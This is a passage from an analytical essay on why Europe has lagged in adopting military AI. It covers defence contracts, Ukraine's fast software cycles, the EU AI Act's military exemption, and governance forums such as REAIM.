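Armed forces have been moving faster through direct contracts with newer companies. Germany has hired Helsing and Saab to add AI to the Eurofighter's electronic warfare system, and has a separate €269 million contract with Helsing for loitering munitions. Army Recognition's *France deploys Mistral AI across military to accelerate operational decision making* reports that in December 2025 France signed a three-year framework agreement with Mistral, a Paris developer of large language models, and that AMIAD will steer the agreement. In 2025 Britain announced Asgard, a network that links sensors, decision-support software and weapons. These governments are at least buying AI as well as researching it, though a contract or an announcement doesn't prove that units can use a system in combat.

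Older companies remain important because they own the aircraft, ships and radars that much of the software must go into. A start-up may have a good program but no access to the weapon it is meant for. Some older companies have bought the expertise they lacked. In 2024 the French engine maker Safran bought Preligens, which uses AI to analyse satellite images. Papaemmanuel and Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *Europe at the Crossroads of DefTech*, argue that governments should deliberately combine the robustness of large groups with the agility of start-ups.

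Software firms often sell a continuing service with updates and technical support, while traditional manufacturers deliver a finished product. This suits AI, which needs frequent changes, but it leaves armed forces dependent on the supplier. In *Public–Private Relationships in European Defence Tech*, Sylvia finds that three American companies, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, dominate the cloud services relevant to European defence. Even France's most powerful military AI computer uses American design and Nvidia chips. Europe's new firms have reduced its dependence more in some areas, such as drones, than in the underlying infrastructure.

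Ukraine is the best evidence that forces can adopt AI much faster. Ministère des Armées' *Defence AI* estimates that drone software at the front lasts less than 12 weeks before the enemy finds a flaw it can exploit. Soldiers and start-ups develop most of Ukraine's drones and their software, and change both as the fighting changes. By comparison, Britain promised in 2023 to get digital programmes from identified need to front line within three years, which is long enough for the enemy in Ukraine to defeat a dozen versions of the software.

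Ukraine's Delta system also supports Soare's point about data. It combines information from trackers, radars, satellites and digital maps to show commanders friendly and enemy positions, and AI helps with the analysis. The Ukrainians developed it in coordination with NATO. But they were fighting for survival under one national command, and they could accept failures that a peacetime ministry would have to explain to parliament. Other European governments can copy Ukraine's short update cycles and the close contact between its soldiers and programmers more easily than they can recreate its wartime urgency.

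Germany is trying to import some of this experience directly through "Brave Germany", a programme it launched with Ukraine in May 2026 that includes about 5,000 AI-enabled strike drones. The agreement is bilateral, and most recent progress has similarly come from national ministries choosing and paying for systems that private companies build. The EU has mainly supported research, while NATO has contributed standards and coordination, which get less publicity than drone contracts and are easy to underestimate.

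This fits Soare's claim that regional approaches lag, but it also suggests that fragmentation does not always slow adoption. ICDS notes that national projects can move faster and respond to immediate needs, and France and Germany have done so without waiting for their neighbours. For a large country, going alone may be the quickest way to get AI into service. The problems come later, when its forces have to operate with others, and they are worst for smaller countries that cannot afford their own systems.

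## Strategic outlook and rules

European governments also disagree about what AI is for, which makes it harder for them to adopt it together. In her 2020 EUISS brief, Soare argued that Europeans, except perhaps the French, saw AI mainly as a matter of economic competitiveness. Many feared that their continent would become a "digital colony" if it did not close the technology gap. The United States, by contrast, was preparing for military competition with China and, to a lesser extent, Russia. Soare wrote that Washington believed it was quickly running out of time to modernise its forces before China reached strategic parity.

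This difference affects who takes charge and how serious a delay seems. An economics ministry that fears losing export markets will put its money into research, training and help for manufacturers, and a two-year delay may mean some lost sales. A defence ministry that expects a rival to catch up by a certain date has more reason to give soldiers unfinished software and improve it as they use it.

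Europeans also saw China differently, as a rival mostly in trade and technology, and they had few forces to send to the Indo-Pacific. In 2020 neither the EU nor NATO was prepared to call China a threat, and according to the brief, 34% of NATO's members were using Chinese AI surveillance technology.

Soare offers little evidence in the brief for her general contrast between European and American attitudes. She supports the contrast with a European Commission white paper on AI, and the French exception with a 2019 paper by Ulrike Franke. But the Commission has almost no authority over armed forces, so its white paper would probably have had an economic slant whatever defence ministries thought.

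### Reluctance to discuss military AI

Franke's own evidence is better. In *Not smart enough* (2019), a paper for the European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, she compared France, Germany and Britain using official documents, interviews and reports on industry projects. She found that European officials seemed uncomfortable discussing military AI, except for limits on "killer robots". At least eight EU members, which then included Britain, had published national AI strategies or similar documents, but only France's discussed defence in detail.

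Of the countries she compared, France and Germany differed most. The French defence ministry's 2019 strategy described the United States and China as AI superpowers and repeatedly warned against depending on other countries. Germany's 47-page national strategy, led by the research, economics and labour ministries, contained one sentence on defence, which left the subject to the defence ministry. When a German army unit published its own paper on AI in October 2019, one of its authors told Franke that the ministry was not particularly pleased. Britain was in between, with many projects but no overall strategy.

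Franke notes that despite the reluctance to talk about military AI, defence companies in all three countries were developing AI-enabled systems, including Britain's Taranis drone and the French-led nEUROn. But it is hard to plan joint projects with a government that won't say what it wants. Franke warned that FCAS could run into trouble if France pushed for more AI than Germany would accept, although other disputes ended the fighter programme first.

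Soare's account of Germany is now out of date. Oxford Analytica finds that military AI has become a priority for EU members since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and Germany now has a detailed AI concept and a strike drone programme with Ukraine. Adoption sped up once the threat became obvious, as it should have if Soare was right that a weaker sense of military threat had slowed Europe down. But defence budgets rose at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the change came from urgency and how much from money.

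Europe still lacks a common plan. Clingendael (2025), the Dutch institute of international relations, found no viable short-term strategy for military AI in the EU's rearmament plans. *Europe's defence tech push risks outpacing strategy, Carnegie warns* (bne IntelliNews, 2026) reports a warning from Carnegie Europe analysts that the rush into defence technology could undermine European security unless policymakers work out how the technology should change military power.

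### Whether AI would make Europe more autonomous

In her 2021 RSIS commentary, Soare wrote that Europeans were trying to speed up AI adoption to achieve strategic autonomy. Surprisingly, in *Algorithmic Power?* she calls military AI a "distraction" from that aim.

Soare argues that AI can't remove Europe's main obstacles to acting alone. If software detects a suspicious pattern in the movements of Russian ships near undersea cables, European governments still have to agree on whether the ships are a threat and whether to use force. She writes that AI can deliver information but not political consensus, and so won't cure Europe's "bias for inaction". She doubts that majority voting on foreign policy would be enough either. Governments might not trust data or algorithms from another country, and some have much better intelligence than others.

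The EU also had no regular common assessment of its rivals' work on military AI, and no strategy for using AI to gain an advantage over them. Its planned rapid response force of 5,000 troops was smaller than the American contingent that secured Kabul airport in August 2021. As evidence of Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers, Soare cites figures showing that the largest European cloud provider earned less than 1% of cloud revenue in Europe, and that no European manufacturer made competitive chips for advanced AI.

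"Distraction" is probably too strong. Europeans rely on the United States for much of their intelligence, and software that helps them analyse their own satellite images would make them somewhat less dependent. Soare accepts in the chapter that European AI could reduce dependence on outsiders. Her narrower claim, that AI will do little for autonomy without a common political and military approach, is much easier to defend.

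It also bears on the idea of Europe as a "third way". In civilian technology, this could mean a European model of AI different from the American and Chinese ones, which the EU can attempt by regulating its own large market. In defence, it might mean keeping an equal distance from Washington and Beijing. American officials feared this, and Europe lacked the military means to do it. Soare doesn't recommend it. In 2021 she called the transatlantic partnership central and hoped for closer cooperation with the Biden administration on military AI.

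### Whether regulation holds Europe back

In *Algorithmic Power?*, Soare comes close to the common explanation that Europe lags because it regulates technology before building it. She describes the EU's approach as normative and "over-regulatory". She argues that political leaders want to limit autonomous systems and the spread of the technology, but give officers and technical staff no clear direction on how AI should improve Europe's forces. She says this puts a "normative glass ceiling" on innovation.

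Soare criticizes Europe more for lacking military goals than for having burdensome laws. She also gives evidence that the EU had trouble agreeing on rules. In 2020 Germany proposed common norms for the responsible military use of AI and for exports of AI-enabled weapons, but the effort failed because other members opposed it. She still wants Europe to help shape the rules for military AI, as she urged in her 2020 brief and her 2021 commentary.

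The AI Act cannot directly hold back purely military AI, because it excludes systems that companies sell, or governments use, exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. CMS explains that the exclusion depends on the system's purpose. A company that sells a targeting program only to armies does not have to comply, but if it sells an image recognition program to both armies and port operators, the civilian product must comply. The Act also covers police use of a program built for soldiers.

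The Act also came too late to explain the lag. Soare's account mostly describes Europe in 2021, when the Act was only a proposal. Its most demanding duties, for high-risk systems such as those used in hiring or critical infrastructure, still do not apply. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

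The Act can still affect military suppliers, because many of them also have civilian customers. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX told Tech Policy Press that military systems developed with classified or biased data might not meet EU standards if later adapted for civilian use. A company that hopes to sell to both markets therefore has a reason to follow the civilian rules from the start, but doing so costs money that a small company might prefer to spend on its product.

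The best argument for blaming regulation is that it weakens the civilian industry from which armies now buy much of their AI. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Raluca Csernatoni, who studies European defence and technology, describes the view that the EU's attachment to rules drives away investment and talent. If this view is right, exempting military products would solve only part of the problem, because the companies that might have made those products never get started.

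It is hard to test whether regulation has kept companies from being founded. Mistral signed its agreement with the French armed forces four months after the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began to apply, so the Act has not prevented all such deals. American companies must also comply when they sell in the EU, but the burden may still fall more heavily on European companies because they usually depend more on European customers. Regulation could explain more of the lag in future, but it explains little of the lag that Soare described in 2021.

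One EU rule does affect military AI directly, because the European Defence Fund makes human control a condition of its support, according to CMS. The condition applies only to projects that take the Fund's money, and governments can pay for other work themselves. The Pentagon's 2019 AI strategy also had ethics and safety among its five pillars, alongside developing AI-enabled capabilities. According to Soare, Europe's problem was that it had much less of a plan than the United States for using the technology.

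### Taking the rules outside the EU

When European governments do discuss rules for military AI, they often go elsewhere. Javadi, Onderco and Vanhoonacker (2025), in *The European Union's missing voice*, ask why. They examine the preferences of Austria, France, Germany and the Netherlands between 2019 and 2024 across four forums:

- the EU itself;
- the United Nations;
- the Political Declaration, a set of voluntary principles that the United States launched in 2023;
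- REAIM, a series of summits on responsible military AI that began in The Hague the same year.

Javadi and his co-authors compare how binding each forum's results are and how much it includes people from outside government. The four countries wanted different policies, but all favoured flexible groups of states outside the EU. The researchers conclude that this left the EU "marginalised not by default, but by design".

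Javadi and colleagues find that the EU's limited legal power over defence, the usual explanation, does not adequately explain why regional approaches to military AI lag. The EU has given Ukraine robust support since 2022 and has taken part in other arms control forums, so governments could probably have found a way to use it for military AI if they had wanted to. This suggests that regional approaches lag partly because governments choose not to rely on them. The study covers only four of the 27 EU members. It is also about rules, so it does not show that governments avoid the EU for the same reasons when they develop or buy AI.

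Flexible forums can attract many countries, but their agreements are weak. The European Leadership Network's *What does global military AI governance need* reports that 57 states supported the first REAIM call to action, including China and every EU member except Austria and Ireland. When the organisers offered more concrete policies in February 2026, only about a third of the countries present signed, according to Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). ThePrint lists Germany, France and the Netherlands among the signatories. The United States and China did not sign, even though the declaration was not binding. Some delegates said that tension between Washington and its European allies had made countries hesitant to sign.

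*Navigating the AI frontier*, an article about the lessons of the war in Ukraine, argues that strong regulation of military AI is unlikely, especially through formal organisations like NATO, partly because the war has blurred the line between civilian and military technology. In *Algorithmic Power?*, Soare thought cyber defence was a natural area for NATO and the EU to cooperate, since both had already made AI for cyber defence a priority. But Turkey was blocking the full alignment of some EU and NATO operating procedures.

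There is still a case for giving the EU a larger role. Csernatoni argued in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment that national rules are not enough, because the effects of military AI cross borders and governments already cooperate on defence through the European Defence Fund. SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, suggests borrowing from the process behind the AI Act, for example by starting from specific risks and setting up a body to collect and share information. The EU could do some of this without deciding what national armies buy.

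Waiting may reduce Europe's influence. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* warns that the EU will have less control over AI standards if its members' forces come to depend more on American systems. Soare raised a similar concern in *Algorithmic Power?*, where she wrote that an approach built on norms without a technological base could work only as long as the American and Chinese digital worlds did not split further apart.

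### Whether Europe should want to catch up

Csernatoni gives a reason to question the assumption, made so far, that Europe ought to adopt military AI faster. She argues that the EU's defence initiatives are changing its identity from a purely civilian actor into a potential military and technological power. If officials come to value technology mainly for its military uses, they may favour weapons over other kinds of innovation and treat safeguards as obstacles, which would be hard to reconcile with the EU's stated commitment to human-centred AI. In her 2025 paper, she also warns that loosening regulation to compete could weaken oversight and the EU's credibility.

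In 2020, almost every European ally expected the United States to defend it against a Russian attack, and Soare wrote in her brief that year that the American commitment depended partly on whether American and European forces could operate together. European forces that cannot exchange data with American ones make that defence harder and may weaken deterrence. They could also end up relying on American analysis in a crisis, with less ability to check it. Soare warned that this imbalance could slow NATO's decisions and increase the risk that the United States would draw its allies into an unintended conflict. If so, refusing to adopt AI would not keep Europeans out of AI-enabled wars, and would leave them with less say over how their allies fought.

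This is a good argument for shared data networks and for having enough expertise to question an ally's software, but a weaker one for autonomous strike drones, which would need a separate justification. Soare also recognised that AI could make deterrence harder. If it let small units do the work of large ones, the United States might station fewer troops in Europe, and she doubted that automated warehouses of American equipment would reassure allies as much as American soldiers did.
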